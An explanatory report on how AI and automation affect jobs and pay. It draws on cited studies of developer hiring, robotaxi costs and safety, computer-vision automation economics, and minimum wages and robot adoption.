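Demand for developers partly recovered in 2026 from a deep slump. At the start of May, job advertisements for software developers on the American site Indeed stood at 72% of their February 2020 level, according to FRED's *Software Development Job Postings on Indeed in the United States* (2026). In April, they were 14% higher than a year earlier and over 47% mentioned AI, according to a conference talk by Indeed's chief economist, reported in Fortune (2026). Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) put the rise at 15% in October, with senior and AI-related jobs leading the recovery. But demand for engineers had stalled by November, according to Rachitsky's *State of the tech job market* (2026), which draws on job openings at over 9,000 technology companies and records of people changing jobs.

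Indeed Hiring Lab, the job site's research arm, found that job advertisements fell most between May 2022 and May 2026 in the occupations most exposed to AI, including software development. But the decline in those occupations began before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so AI did not start it.

Hiring of developers has also fallen less than hiring for many other jobs at the same companies. IT Brew's *‘AI code apocalypse’ hasn’t hit engineers as hard* cites a finding by the investment firm SignalFire that large technology companies' hiring of engineers had fallen by 11% since 2019, while their overall hiring had fallen by 25%. If AI's ability to do a job alone determined how many people companies hire for it, hiring of engineers should have fallen by more than the average.

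Employment of young developers in the United States has fallen by 20%, according to Tech Times UK. Junior developers' employment has dropped steeply since around late 2022, with no comparable decline among mid-career and senior developers. Job advertisements can rise even as employment falls because, as Haldar points out on his blog, they show how many people companies want to hire, not how many have jobs.

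This pattern differs from the one in customer support, where an AI assistant helped newcomers most. He and colleagues found no significant difference between junior and senior engineers in how much AI increased their output, so the gap probably isn't due to AI helping senior staff more. More likely, agents can now do the small fixes that companies used to give beginners, while companies still need experienced people to decide what to build and judge the results. Companies can make this change without dismissing anyone, by offering fewer entry-level jobs. Fewer beginners would then become the experienced developers that companies now want to hire, and Punongbayan fears a similar loss of training in Philippine call centres.

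## Driverless taxis, where AI replaces the worker completely

AI drives robotaxis with nobody at the wheel, whereas people at software companies still review much of what AI produces. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, gives more than half a million rides a week in American cities, according to Sataua's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Tesla's robotaxis drove more miles than Waymo's in Austin for one week, but Waymo's still drive seven times as many nationally, as Lambert reports in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (2026). In China, the technology company Baidu runs a similar service called Apollo Go.

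### How well the cars drive

Crashes are easy to count, so driving is one of the few jobs in which AI can be compared with people on a measure that clearly matters. Waymo's cars drove more than 270 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. The company found that over those miles they were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, and 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or worse.

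Waymo did the analysis itself and has an interest in the result. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, which makes it hard to draw firm conclusions from miles driven by earlier versions. Still, Waymo's cars would be no safer than human drivers only if the company had overstated the human injury-crash rate more than fivefold.

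Crash rates don't capture every failure. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on a California freeway. In a separate incident, a Waymo car tried to get around police cars that were holding back traffic. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles called the cars an "imminent hazard" on freeways and barred them from driving there without a human driver. Waymo says the incidents caused no injuries or collisions. The cars seem safer than human drivers overall, but worse in some unusual situations that most people handle easily.

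AI has fully replaced drivers at the wheel, but people still do other parts of the work. Remote staff help cars that run into trouble, and Reimer objects to calling the service autonomous because of the "human components behind the scenes". Some former Lyft drivers now clean and service Waymo's cars, according to Landymore's *Former Lyft Drivers Now Doing Menial Tasks for Their Waymo Overlords* (2026).

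### What a ride costs

Robotaxi companies do not seem to have published a full breakdown of their costs per ride, but more is known about rides with human drivers. In San Francisco, the median price of such a ride was $16.95 in the second quarter of 2026, and ride-hailing platforms such as Uber and Lyft typically kept $1.64, according to Gridwise's *Robotaxis are active in more cities than ever*, which uses data from drivers. Most of the other $15 or so goes to the driver, but only some of it pays for the driver's time. The rest covers the car, fuel, cleaning and repairs, which a robotaxi company also has to pay for.

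Driverless cars are getting cheaper, at least in China. In 2024, Yicai Global reported that Apollo Go's newest model cost 200,000 yuan ($27,500), 60% less than the one before. If a car gives 20 rides a day for five years, the new model costs 75 cents per ride, down from $1.88. A $150,000 car would cost $4.11 per ride. The number of rides per car is a guess because Waymo keeps its fleet size secret, as Herger notes in *4 Million Trips Per Month* (2026).

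The table below compares the two kinds of ride, using the $150,000 car. The total for the human driver and the platform's share are close to Gridwise's figures for San Francisco, and all the other figures are assumptions.

| Cost per ride | Human driver | Robotaxi |
|---|---|---|
| Driver's time | $10.00 | – |
| Remote assistance | – | $1.50 |
| Vehicle and sensors | $2.00 | $4.10 |
| Cleaning and servicing | $0.40 | $2.50 |
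| Fuel or charging | $1.50 | $1.20 |
| Insurance and taxes | $1.50 | $1.50 |
| Running the platform | $1.60 | $1.60 |
| Total before development costs | $17.00 | $12.40 |

On these numbers, the robotaxi saves $4.60 a ride, which is less than half the cost of the driver's time. Labour's share of the cost also falls from about 60% to at most a third, even if the people who clean the cars or help remotely all earn a decent wage.

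The saving depends on keeping the cars busy. At 10 rides a day instead of 20, the vehicle alone costs $8.20 a ride and the saving shrinks to 50 cents. This favours human drivers at rush hour, because a company with enough robotaxis for the busiest hours has to leave many of them idle the rest of the day. The saving also depends on how many cars each remote worker can look after. This example assumes that remote workers cost $30 an hour and look after 20 cars each, and that each car gives one ride an hour. If they could look after only four cars each, remote assistance would cost $7.50 a ride and the robotaxi would be the more expensive option.

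Waymo must also recover its development costs. It raised $16 billion from investors in 2026, according to Quartz. Some of that money will presumably buy cars, but Waymo also spent heavily in earlier years, so $16 billion is a rough proxy for the cost of development. At $4.60 a ride, recovering it would take about 3.5 billion rides, or more than 130 years at half a million rides a week. At 10 million a week, it would take less than seven years. Investors are therefore betting on a much larger market. The consulting firm McKinsey expects robotaxis to bring in up to $430 billion in 2035, according to Kunde's *Robotaxis* (2026). Once the development money is spent, however, adding another car makes financial sense as long as that car covers its own costs.

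The writer Cory Doctorow (2026) doubts that robotaxis will ever make financial sense. He argues in *Uber's labor crash* that drivers earn too little for replacing them to pay off. In the example above, the robotaxi's advantage would disappear if the driver's time cost $5.40 a ride instead of $10. As the break-even rule implies, low pay can protect drivers' jobs, but only by reducing their income.

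### Fares and market share

Robotaxis are not always cheaper for passengers. *Waymo Comes to San Diego* (2026), a post on the local blog State of This City, reports that Waymo charged 10–27% more than Uber and Lyft in March 2026, though the *Weekly Roundup* on the trade site The Rideshare Guy describes a narrowing gap. But NBC Chicago found in 2024 that a 16-minute Apollo Go ride in Beijing cost 10.36 yuan, about half the price of an ordinary ride-hailing trip.

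Neither fare shows what the ride cost to provide. Waymo can charge more than its rivals if enough passengers prefer its cars, even if its costs are lower. Apollo Go was offering discounts and had not yet broken even in Wuhan, its largest market, so its fares were low partly because Baidu was willing to lose money.

The research firm YipitData estimates that Waymo received 15% of ride-hailing spending in San Francisco and Los Angeles in June 2026, and 16% in Phoenix. These figures come from *Waymo забрала до 19% рынка такси в крупных городах США* (Darth Sahara, 2026), a Russian summary of a Business Insider story. Baidu's chief executive put Apollo Go's share of ride-hailing in Wuhan at only about 1% in August 2024, when it had around 400 cars there.

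Human drivers have lost fewer rides than a 15% share suggests, because some passengers would otherwise have taken a bus, driven themselves or stayed at home. In YipitData's *Uber Riders Who Adopted Waymo Grew Total Rideshare Trips 11.0%* (2026), Uber trips fell by 13.8% among customers who had started using Waymo and by 13.2% among those who never had. The new Waymo users took 11% more rides in total. However, there were only 268 of them, and they were unusually heavy Uber users who might have taken more Uber trips without Waymo.

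*Beyond Automation* (Shen, Liang and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence that robotaxis create extra demand. It studied a ride-hailing platform in Asia that offers both robotaxis and cars with human drivers. Customers willing to take either got whichever was available, so it was largely a matter of chance who tried a robotaxi. Those who did took 23.2% more rides a week afterwards. Even the rides they ordered without the robotaxi option increased by 10.2%.

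Some of those extra rides came from competing platforms, so drivers on those platforms may have lost them. But customers who used only this platform also rode more in the areas with robotaxis, which suggests the market grew. Human drivers benefited because the same app sent passengers to them when no robotaxi was free. Waymo's own app doesn't give passengers the option of a human driver.

### What has happened to drivers' pay

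There is no good study of how robotaxis have affected drivers' earnings in the United States. Darth Sahara points out that public data do not combine drivers' trips, hours, time without passengers and net hourly pay for the areas where robotaxis operate. Gridwise's data come closest, but they cannot separate the effect of robotaxis from the effects of other changes in a city.

The results differ from city to city. San Francisco drivers earned 16% more per quarter in mid-2026 than two years earlier. Passengers paid the same, but the median platform fee fell from $3.10 to $1.64 a trip. That left drivers about 11% more of each fare, which could explain much of the increase. Uber and Lyft may have given up some of their income to keep drivers and compete with Waymo. But according to Gridwise, drivers' gross pay per trip also rose nationwide, by 7.6% in the last year alone, so San Francisco's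 increase may not be unusual.

In Los Angeles, platforms' fee rates fell by only 3.3%, compared with 46.3% in San Francisco. Los Angeles drivers have been working less and earning less overall since Waymo arrived, according to Tidmarsh's *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (2026). Earlier Gridwise data, described in The Rideshare Guy's *Gridwise Data Shows AVs Starting to Bite Into Human Rideshare*, shows that drivers' trips per hour also fell in late 2025, by nearly 10% in Los Angeles, 5.3% across five areas with robotaxis and 2.6% nationwide.

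Drivers in Atlanta also report falling incomes, but their union has no aggregated data and accepts that higher fuel and insurance costs could be partly responsible, according to Axios' *Atlanta rideshare drivers push back against robotaxis* (2026). Atlanta was one of only three large metropolitan areas where the hourly earnings of ride-hailing and delivery workers rose in 2025, according to figures in The Rideshare Guy's *Weekly Roundup*.

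Only one study, from Wuhan, tries to isolate the effect of robotaxis on taxi drivers' earnings. Yu et al. collected over 200,000 daily records of drivers' incomes and compared how incomes changed for drivers affected by robotaxis and for a comparison group (a difference-in-differences method). They estimate that Apollo Go reduced the average driver's daily income by 10.9% in the short run. Drivers they surveyed also reported longer hours and more stress.

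That is a surprisingly large effect for a service with about 1% of the city's ride-hailing market. It could be right if Apollo Go concentrated on the areas where these taxi drivers found most of their passengers, or if its discounts pushed down other fares. Competition from other human drivers may also have reduced pay. The number of registered ride-hailing drivers in China rose from 4.4 million to 7 million in two years, according to a 2024 report in Inquirer Plus. KrASIA reported that ride-hailing drivers' average daily income in Guangzhou fell by 9% in the five months to May 2024, in a market crowded with new drivers. The Wuhan estimate is therefore credible evidence that robotaxis lowered incomes, but the size of the effect is less certain.

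Job statistics may miss the work that drivers lose to robotaxis. Most Uber and Lyft drivers are self-employed, so nobody lays them off when robotaxis take their passengers. Instead, they wait longer between trips and earn less per hour, and some eventually stop driving because the pay is too low. Uber announced 3,300 layoffs in September 2026 as competition from robotaxis grew, according to Gunn's *Uber to lay off 3,300 employees as competition with robotaxis grow* (2026), but it was laying off employees, not drivers.

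### Why robotaxis spread slowly

Klarna's AI assistant was handling two thirds of the company's customer service chats within a month of launch. A robotaxi company can also copy its software easily, but each copy needs a car. The world had about 8,000 commercial robotaxis at the end of 2025, more than twice as many as a year earlier, according to International Energy Agency figures cited in Salvador's *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics* (2026). If the fleet doubled every year and each car did the work of three people, it would take just over eight years to match the 7 million ride-hailing drivers in China alone. Long-run models of AI that can do physical work also need to account for how fast companies can build the machines.

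Current plans are more modest. When Uber, the carmaker Lucid and the self-driving company Nuro announced their partnership in 2025, they planned to deploy at least 20,000 robotaxis over six years. They did not begin testing without safety drivers in the San Francisco Bay Area until November 2026, and they expect to carry paying passengers in early 2027, according to Gil's *Uber’s Robotaxis Are Going Fully Driverless in the Bay Area* (2026).

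Companies also need permission to operate, and regulators can withdraw it from a whole fleet at once. After California's freeway ban, Waymo stopped driverless freeway rides in all five of the 13 areas where it had offered them, as Aguilar Prieto reports in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026). It had also paused them in May because of similar incidents, then brought them back gradually from late July. It now has to convince California that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles.

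China reacted even more strongly after more than a hundred Apollo Go cars froze at the same time in Wuhan on 31 March 2026, trapping some passengers for up to two hours. A few weeks later the government suspended new permits nationwide, which stopped companies from enlarging their fleets or entering more cities, according to Fortune (2026). Baidu's fleet in Wuhan went out of service during the investigation, and taxi drivers who had lost their work got it back, according to ChinaTechNews' *China's workers losing jobs due to rapid AI rollout* (2026). As long as a fault in shared software can stop every driverless car in a city at once, cities have a reason to keep some human drivers available.

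Drivers have also organised against robotaxis. In Wuhan they petitioned the transport authority to limit Apollo Go, according to Bangkok Post's *Baidu robotaxis draw complaints from human drivers*. The Atlanta union wants a ban on robotaxi pickups at the airport, a cap on the number of robotaxis, and a fund, paid for by the companies, to help displaced drivers find other work.

If companies had to pay into such a fund for every robotaxi ride, robotaxis would cost more relative to human drivers, which would slow the switch. Raising drivers' pay could speed it up. Shen and colleagues describe a model by Castro and Frazelle in which higher pay for drivers leads a platform to use more robotaxis, leaving fewer rides for human drivers.

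## Computer vision, where training costs decide what is automated

Waymo can hope to spread its development costs over billions of rides because driving is much the same job everywhere. Most other visual work is divided into many small, different tasks. Inspectors look for scratches on metal parts, radiologists look for fractures, and zoologists identify species. Computer vision, the branch of AI that recognises things in images, can learn many of these tasks, but developers have usually had to train a separate system for each one. The cost of that training can make people cheaper even for a task that AI does equally well.

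Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond AI Exposure*, give the example of a small bakery. Checking food quality makes up about 6% of a baker's duties, and a camera with a trained AI system could spot spoiled ingredients instead. For a bakery with five bakers who each earn $48,000 a year, automating these checks would save about $14,000 a year. Building and maintaining the system would cost far more, so the bakers keep checking the ingredients themselves.

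### The first estimate

Svanberg and colleagues made the same comparison for American businesses outside farming. They searched a government database of what each occupation involves and picked 414 tasks that computer vision might do. They asked people who knew the work how accurate it had to be, and estimated what an AI system with that accuracy would cost over five years. They compared that cost with the pay of the people who do the task, in firms of every size.

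The 414 tasks account for 1.6% of all pay. Firms acting alone would save money by automating tasks that make up 23% of that, or about 0.4% of all pay. While 36% of jobs include at least one task that computer vision could do, only 8% include one that is worth automating.

Most firms are too small to gain from automating much of their visual work. Even a company with 5,000 employees, which is larger than 99.9% of American firms, could profitably automate less than a tenth of it. If one system per task served the whole country, 88% of the work would be worth automating.

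This estimate covers only full substitution. Svanberg and colleagues left out AI that is less accurate than a competent worker, because an employer would dismiss a person who performed that badly. But a less accurate system can still do part of a task, and it costs less to develop.

### Why the last gains in accuracy cost the most

In *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) let firms choose how accurate to make their AI. Four of them also worked on the 2024 estimate. They studied 420 visual tasks in 263 occupations and surveyed 3,778 people who knew the jobs. They asked these people how often workers normally make mistakes at each task, and how often someone who had to guess, for example while blindfolded, would be wrong.

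The researchers also needed to know how complicated each task was, so they had the AI model GPT-4o split the tasks into separate decisions and count the possible answers to each, then checked its work by hand. A truck driver who inspects a vehicle makes about 20 decisions with two possible answers each, such as whether there is enough oil. A zoologist who identifies an animal may make a single decision with 500 possible answers.

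To find out what accuracy costs, Li and colleagues took a vision model that could already recognise 500 kinds of object and trained it further on new ones, which is called fine-tuning. They tried 80 set-ups with between 2 and 500 possible answers, between 13 and 1,300 example images per answer, and models of four sizes. The results fit this formula:

loss = e^k · (α/N^a + β/T^b + σ/P^c + G)

The loss measures how much uncertainty about the right answer remains after the AI has processed the image. N is the number of training images, T the number of training steps, and P the number of parameters, which are the adjustable values inside the model. The other letters are constants, most of which depend on how many answers are possible. For a question with two answers, b is 0.4, so doubling the training steps removes about a quarter of the uncertainty that comes from too little training. The next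 doubling costs twice as much and removes only about a quarter of what is left.

Li and colleagues then assume that a worker's time is proportional to the uncertainty she has to resolve. This draws on psychology experiments in which people took longer to choose when the outcome was more uncertain. In the notation of the break-even rule, where r is the share of human time that a task still takes, the share that AI saves is

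1 − r = (H_guess − H_AI) / (H_guess − H_worker)

H_guess is the uncertainty before anyone looks at the image, H_AI is the uncertainty left after the AI processes it, and H_worker is the uncertainty left after a competent worker looks at it. If the AI is as accurate as the worker, the fraction equals 1, r is zero, and the AI does all the visual work.

A small system with 250,000 parameters saves 80% of human time on a question with two possible answers. A system with 20 times the parameters, trained for five times as many steps on four times as many images, saves 91%. Training compute grows with parameters times steps, so the larger system needs about 100 times as much compute to save another 11 percentage points. On a question with 500 possible answers, the same upgrade raises the saving from 35% to 75%.

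A firm in this model keeps improving its system until a further gain in accuracy would cost more than the human time it saves. If the firm reaches that point before the AI matches a worker, it automates only part of the work. If the cost of engineers and training exceeds the savings at every level of accuracy, the firm does not use AI.

### What firms would automate on their own

When every firm has to build its own systems, 10.8% of visual work, measured by pay, is worth automating, 8.4% partially and 2.4% fully. More than 99.99% of firms would automate nothing, so the savings would come from a few very large ones.

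This is less than half of the earlier 23%, even though firms now have the extra option of automating part of a task, probably because the two estimates assume different costs. Li and colleagues assume, for instance, that a system needs retraining six times a year instead of once, and that developers go through a thousand rounds of training before they have a finished version. They also list a processor's speed as 4 trillion operations an hour, whereas Svanberg and colleagues use 4 trillion a second. The hourly figure may be a misprint, but if Li and colleagues used it in their calculation, they overestimated the cost of compute, and firms would go further towards full automation than the estimated 2.4%.

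Engineers are a large fixed cost in either case. Li and colleagues estimate that they cost $2.14 million to build a system and $295,000 a year to maintain it, or about $3.5 million over five years. Both estimates take this cost from a single IBM forecasting project that did not involve images. The cost for a simple inspection camera could be much lower.

### What changes when firms share a system

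Li and colleagues find that 96.7% of the pay for visual work is worth automating if one system serves a whole industry group, a category about as narrow as bakeries. The share is 99.6% if one system serves the entire economy.

Under the break-even rule, a system that is too expensive for one firm can pay for itself when many firms share it. Suppose a system that inspects parts costs $1 million to develop (D). Each inspection costs $10 when done by a person (w) and 10 cents when done by the AI (m), and a tenth of the human work remains (r = 0.1). Each inspection by AI then saves $8.90, so the system pays for itself after about 112,000 inspections. A firm with 20,000 inspections therefore keeps its inspectors, but a supplier that serves 1,000 such firms builds the system.

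Suppose that another $5 million would make the system accurate enough to work without human help. The table shows the cost per inspection in that case.

| Number of inspections | People only | AI and people | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | $10.00 | $51.10 | $300.10 |
| 200,000 | $10.00 | $6.10 | $30.10 |
| 20 million | $10.00 | $1.15 | $0.40 |

Eliminating the last tenth of the human work costs five times as much as eliminating the first nine tenths. A firm with 200,000 inspections would stop at partial automation, because automating the rest would save it only $200,000. A supplier with 20 million inspections would save $20 million, so it would pay for full automation.

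A large supplier can also spend more on training to make each use cheaper. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) calculates when this pays off by dividing the extra training cost by the saving per unit of output. One of its examples is a small Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, which Meta trained on about 1,875 tokens per parameter. A model of that size would get less training if training were the only cost, but small models are cheap to run.

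Who gains from a shared system depends on its price. In the example, the version that leaves a tenth of the work to people costs the supplier 15 cents per inspection and saves its customers $9 in wages. Competing suppliers would push the price down towards their costs. But members of the 2024 team warn in Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* that high development costs could create natural monopolies, in which the market supports only one provider. A monopolist could charge $8.50 per inspection, and firms would still replace most of their inspectors. Most of the money that used to pay wages would then go to the supplier.

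Getting a thousand firms to use the same system takes time. Svanberg and colleagues point out that a system that finds broken bones on X-rays may not be able to find cancer on an ultrasound scan. Firms may refuse to share the images that a supplier needs for training, and sellers of business software may win only a fifth of the customers they pitch to. In simulations by Svanberg and colleagues, automation takes decades to reach its full extent if the market that each system can serve grows by 5% a year, but if it grows by 20% a year, much of the automation happens within ten years. Fin already sells one customer support agent to many businesses, but text is easier to collect than images, and language skills transfer better between uses.

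### Training people and training models

Human workers also need training, but each has to be trained separately, so Banerjee and colleagues spread only the AI's training cost over many uses. If training an inspector costs $20,000, training one for each of a thousand firms costs $20 million, and the firms have to train replacements when those inspectors retire. A supplier that has trained a model can copy it for all thousand firms and pay only for the compute that the copies use. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation could affect the economy, treats AI labour this way, with a fixed amount of compute going to training and the rest available to run copies of the trained AI as "digital workers".

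AI systems need retraining too, because products and surroundings change. Both estimates assume a vision system lasts only five years. Still, a supplier can update every copy at once, whereas a thousand inspectors each have to learn what a new product should look like. But copies also share their faults, as the robotaxi failure in Wuhan showed.

People have an advantage in small tasks because most of their training is general. A baker can learn in minutes what spoiled flour looks like, since she can already see and knows about food. She also uses those abilities in the rest of her work, so the bakery doesn't have to recover their cost from flour inspection. The vision systems in these estimates start with some general ability, but most still need a costly project to adapt them to each new task. General-purpose AI models could remove people's advantage.

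### Whether partial automation will last

Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation is often the best choice in the long run, "not merely a transitional phase on the path to full automation", but their results support this only when each firm builds its own AI. With one system for the whole economy, full automation accounts for 95.8% of the pay for visual work and partial automation for less than 4%. Even the industry groups that choose partial automation would have AI do 93% of the visual work on average. At that level, an employer with 15 full-time inspectors would need only one, unless the amount of work grew.

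Their argument is weaker still for general-purpose models, because developers have already paid to train them for other uses. Li and colleagues mention in a footnote that very large models "would trivially achieve full automation" of reasonably complex tasks. They left such models out because most industrial tasks are simple enough for a small one. The largest model in their experiments had 87.8 million parameters, about a ninetieth as many as the small Llama 3 model. Leaving out large models makes sense if a firm has to pay for the whole model itself, but less sense if it can rent one for a few cents per image.

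General-purpose models are expensive to train, and the cost of training the most advanced ones had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, according to *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024). But the cost of reaching any given level of ability has fallen quickly. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) reports that training a system to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Even expensive training adds little to the cost of each task when a model has millions of users. Running a commercial frontier model usually takes more compute in total than training it, according to *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). The running cost then matters most, as it does for software firms with large compute bills.

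In 2024, Svanberg and colleagues gave two reasons to doubt that general-purpose models would replace specialised ones. They expected progress to slow as training costs rose, but general-purpose models have kept improving and now write most of the code at leading firms. Their other reason, that these models lack private data, still partly holds. A manufacturer in one of their case studies wanted AI to identify its parts from customers' photos of broken ones, and no outside developer was likely to have pictures of them all. Today the manufacturer could give a general-purpose model its catalogue along with each photo. This would save the cost of training but use more compute per request, and the manufacturer would still have to test whether the model can tell similar parts apart.

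General-purpose models also let firms pay for accuracy only where they need it. In Li and colleagues' model, a firm has to buy accuracy in advance by training its system for longer or on more images. *GATE* allows a model that isn't capable enough for a task to make up for it by using much more compute each time it does the task. A firm could use extra compute on the difficult images and very little on the easy ones. People would keep the difficult images only if their time cost less than that extra compute. In the inspection example, the remaining human work costs an average of $1 per inspection. If extra compute could do it for 50 cents, even a small firm would have no financial reason to keep people involved.

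If costs don't rise with accuracy, there is little reason for people and AI to share a task. In the basic model of Banerjee and colleagues, the cheaper of the two does the whole task, unless their costs are equal or something else requires sharing, such as a minimum share of human work. Partial automation could therefore last in medicine or airport security even after it stops being the cheapest option, because the law requires a person's approval.

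The cost of fitting AI into a workplace is a more lasting obstacle. Svanberg and colleagues considered a case where data and compute are free and a firm needs only a small team of engineers. Setting up the system costs $165,000, and maintaining it costs about $123,000 a year. Even then, firms acting alone would automate only 49% of visual work, measured by pay. For the bakery, maintenance alone would cost more than eight times what the system could save. AI that writes code should make the engineering cheaper, but perhaps not by enough. If developers finish 30% more software with AI, as Demirer and colleagues found, a $2.14 million project would still cost about $1.65 million.

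Because of this obstacle, people do small tasks entirely themselves instead of sharing them with AI. A baker could avoid it by photographing her flour and asking a general-purpose model whether the flour has spoiled. This requires almost no development, but it would take her longer than looking at the flour.

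## Minimum wages and factory robots, a test of what wage floors do

The computer vision estimates assume fixed wages and measure how cheap AI has to be before firms switch to it. A minimum wage limits how far workers can compete with machines by accepting lower pay, so it can affect whether people lose their jobs or only part of their pay when machines get cheaper.

Suppose a worker would accept any wage of $10 an hour or more, and an hour of her work brings her employer $20. The table shows what happens when a machine can do the same work at three different costs.

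| Cost of the machine per hour of work | No minimum wage | Minimum wage of $15 |
|---|---|---|
| $18 | She keeps the job, at $10 to $18 | She keeps the job, at $15 to $18 |
| $12 | She keeps the job, at $10 to $12 | She loses the job |
| $6 | She loses the job | She loses the job |

She loses her job because of the minimum wage only if the machine costs between $10 and $15. If it costs more, the minimum can only help her. If it costs less than $10, she would turn down any wage low enough to compete, so abolishing the minimum would not save her job.

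Suppose she earned $15 an hour before the $12 machine arrived. Without a minimum wage, her pay falls by $3 an hour. With one, she loses the job and falls back on alternatives worth $10 an hour to her, so she is $5 an hour worse off. Her employer spends $12 an hour either way, but with the minimum wage that money goes to the machine's supplier instead of to wages.

### Robots in American factories

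Brynjolfsson, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Minimum Wages and Rise of the Robots*, tested whether American manufacturers respond to higher minimum wages by buying robots. They linked Census Bureau records from 1992 to 2021 to customs records of robot imports. According to Lichtenberg's *Top AI economist who found ‘significant and disproportionate impact’ on entry-level jobs* (2026), the sample included about 240,000 single-site firms, and a firm counted as an adopter once it began importing robots from suppliers in Japan, Germany or Switzerland.

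States with high minimum wages differ from other states in many ways that could also affect robot use, so the researchers compared firms in neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a state border. These counties have similar local economies but different minimum wages. A 10% rise in the minimum wage increased robot adoption by 8.4% in this comparison, and by about 8% in a broader comparison of states.

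These percentages are relative to the mean, so 8% means an 8% increase in the usual adoption rate, not a rise of 8 percentage points. If 2 in every 1,000 firms normally start using robots each year, a 10% rise in the minimum wage would increase that to 2.16, or about 38 extra firms out of 240,000. Even if the effect is real, almost every firm could still be without a robot.

The effect in China was also small in absolute terms. *Labor costs and the adoption of robots in China* (Fan, Hu and Tang, 2021) compared neighbouring cities across provincial borders. Between 2008 and 2012, a 10% rise in the minimum wage made a firm 0.11 percentage points more likely to adopt robots, or about 11 extra firms in every 10,000. Between 2004 and 2007 the effect was negligible, as we would expect from the table if robots were at first too expensive to compete with workers even at the higher minimum. According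 to econlife (2026), the American researchers also suspect that their average understates the recent effect, because adoption sped up late in their study period.

In other countries, the firms that responded to higher or new minimum wages by using more robots were mostly those with a lot of work for robots to do. After Turkey raised its minimum wage by 33.5% in 2016, medium-sized and large firms used more robots. When Germany introduced a minimum wage in 2015, the plants most likely to adopt robots were those with many manual workers doing routine tasks.

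One weakness of the American study is that import records miss robots bought from a domestic dealer. Another is that neighbouring counties may not be as alike as they seem. *What's Across the Border?* (Jha, Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez, 2022) re-examined an influential border comparison that had found no effect of minimum wages on restaurant jobs. The result no longer held when the comparison was made across the border within commuting zones, areas within which people travel to work. The robot finding doesn't depend only on comparing neighbouring counties, since comparing whole states gives nearly the same number.

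The study also doesn't measure what happened to the workers. Some firms that adopt robots later employ more people, perhaps by taking business from rivals, which then employ fewer. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020) avoided this problem by studying whole local labour markets. They estimated that one more robot per thousand workers reduced the share of people with jobs by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. Firms adopted those robots for many reasons, so the estimate can't show how many jobs minimum wages eliminated. Robert Seamans, who co-wrote the minimum-wage study, told NYU Stern, in *Minimum Wage Hikes Accelerate the Robot Revolution*, that the research does not imply that minimum wages are inherently harmful. He recommends retraining and other help for workers as firms modernise.

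### Computers in shops and hotels

Most low-paid Americans work outside factories. Hotels, restaurants and shops employed almost half of the workers who earned the minimum wage or slightly more in 2018, according to Dai and Qiu's *Minimum Wage Hikes and Technology Adoption* (2024). Dai and Qiu compared what such businesses spent on information technology after 13 state minimum-wage increases with what businesses just across the state border spent.

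Technology budgets rose by 0.512 percentage points of revenue from an average of 2.289%, a 22.4% increase but only about half a cent per dollar of sales. Each site spent between $10,328 and $66,808 more a year, depending on the method, and acquired an average of two extra computers. Employment was 2.7% lower than it would otherwise have been, and fell most in industries with a lot of routine work.

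Most of the extra spending came from sites whose parent companies had 50 to 499 employees. Smaller companies may not have had enough work to justify the cost, as the break-even rule suggests. Larger ones may already have had the technology, since the sites with the fewest computers per employee responded most.

A higher minimum wage doesn't always lead to more investment. Dai and Qiu cite two American studies in which firms that depend on low-paid labour cut their total capital spending after the minimum wage rose. A restaurant that closes a branch because wages have risen needs fewer ovens as well as fewer cooks. Firms can still spend more on technology that replaces people while cutting their other investment.

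Lordan and Neumark (2017), in *People Versus Machines*, studied workers rather than machines, using surveys of American households from 1980 to 2015. They found that when the minimum wage rose, low-skilled workers in jobs that were easy to automate became more likely to be out of work or in a worse job. In a brief for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, they estimated that a $1 increase lowered the share of low-skilled workers in such jobs by 0.43 percentage points. They did not observe employers buying machines, so some of these workers may have lost their jobs for other reasons. Newsday suggested that some might just have been changing jobs more often.

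### California's $20 fast-food wage

In April 2024 California raised the minimum wage at large fast-food chains from $16 to $20 an hour. The chains already had ordering kiosks and were beginning to test AI that takes spoken orders, so this is one of the few cases where a minimum wage rose steeply when usable AI was available.

Economists disagree about how many jobs California's $20 fast-food minimum wage eliminated. *Employment Effects of California's Fast Food Minimum Wage* (Clemens, Edwards and colleagues, 2025) estimates that fast-food employment was about 3.5% lower after two years than it would otherwise have been. *Labor Market Effects of California's $20 Fast-Food Minimum Wage* (Dube, 2026) estimates that pay rose by about 7%. In a standard comparison with other states, it estimates that employment fell by 0.19% for each 1% rise in pay, which implies a loss of about 1.3%. The loss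 shrank to about 0.3% when Dube gave more weight to states whose earlier employment had moved with California's. Michael Reich of the University of California, Berkeley, found that eligible workers' weekly pay rose by 11% with no fall in employment, according to Fortune (2026).

Even the most pessimistic of these estimates implies that fast-food workers as a group earned more. Out of every 1,000 jobs, 35 would disappear, but if the remaining 965 paid 7% more, total pay would rise by about 3%. Total pay falls only when employment drops by a larger percentage than wages rise. But people who can't find a job get nothing from the higher wage.

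A draft study by Pandit found that employers also cut hours and the number of people on a shift, and cut both more than the number of employees. UC Santa Cruz's *Exploring the potential impacts of California’s minimum wage for fast food workers* describes research by the economist Stephen Owen, whose team examined restaurant owners' records. Labour hours at 18 McDonald's restaurants fell by nearly 12%, the equivalent of 62 full-time jobs. The Burger King, McDonald's and Taco Bell owners had all bought kiosks, and some were trying out AI ordering or automated dishwashing. Owen believes that the higher wage sped this up, but he had no comparable restaurants in other states to check against.

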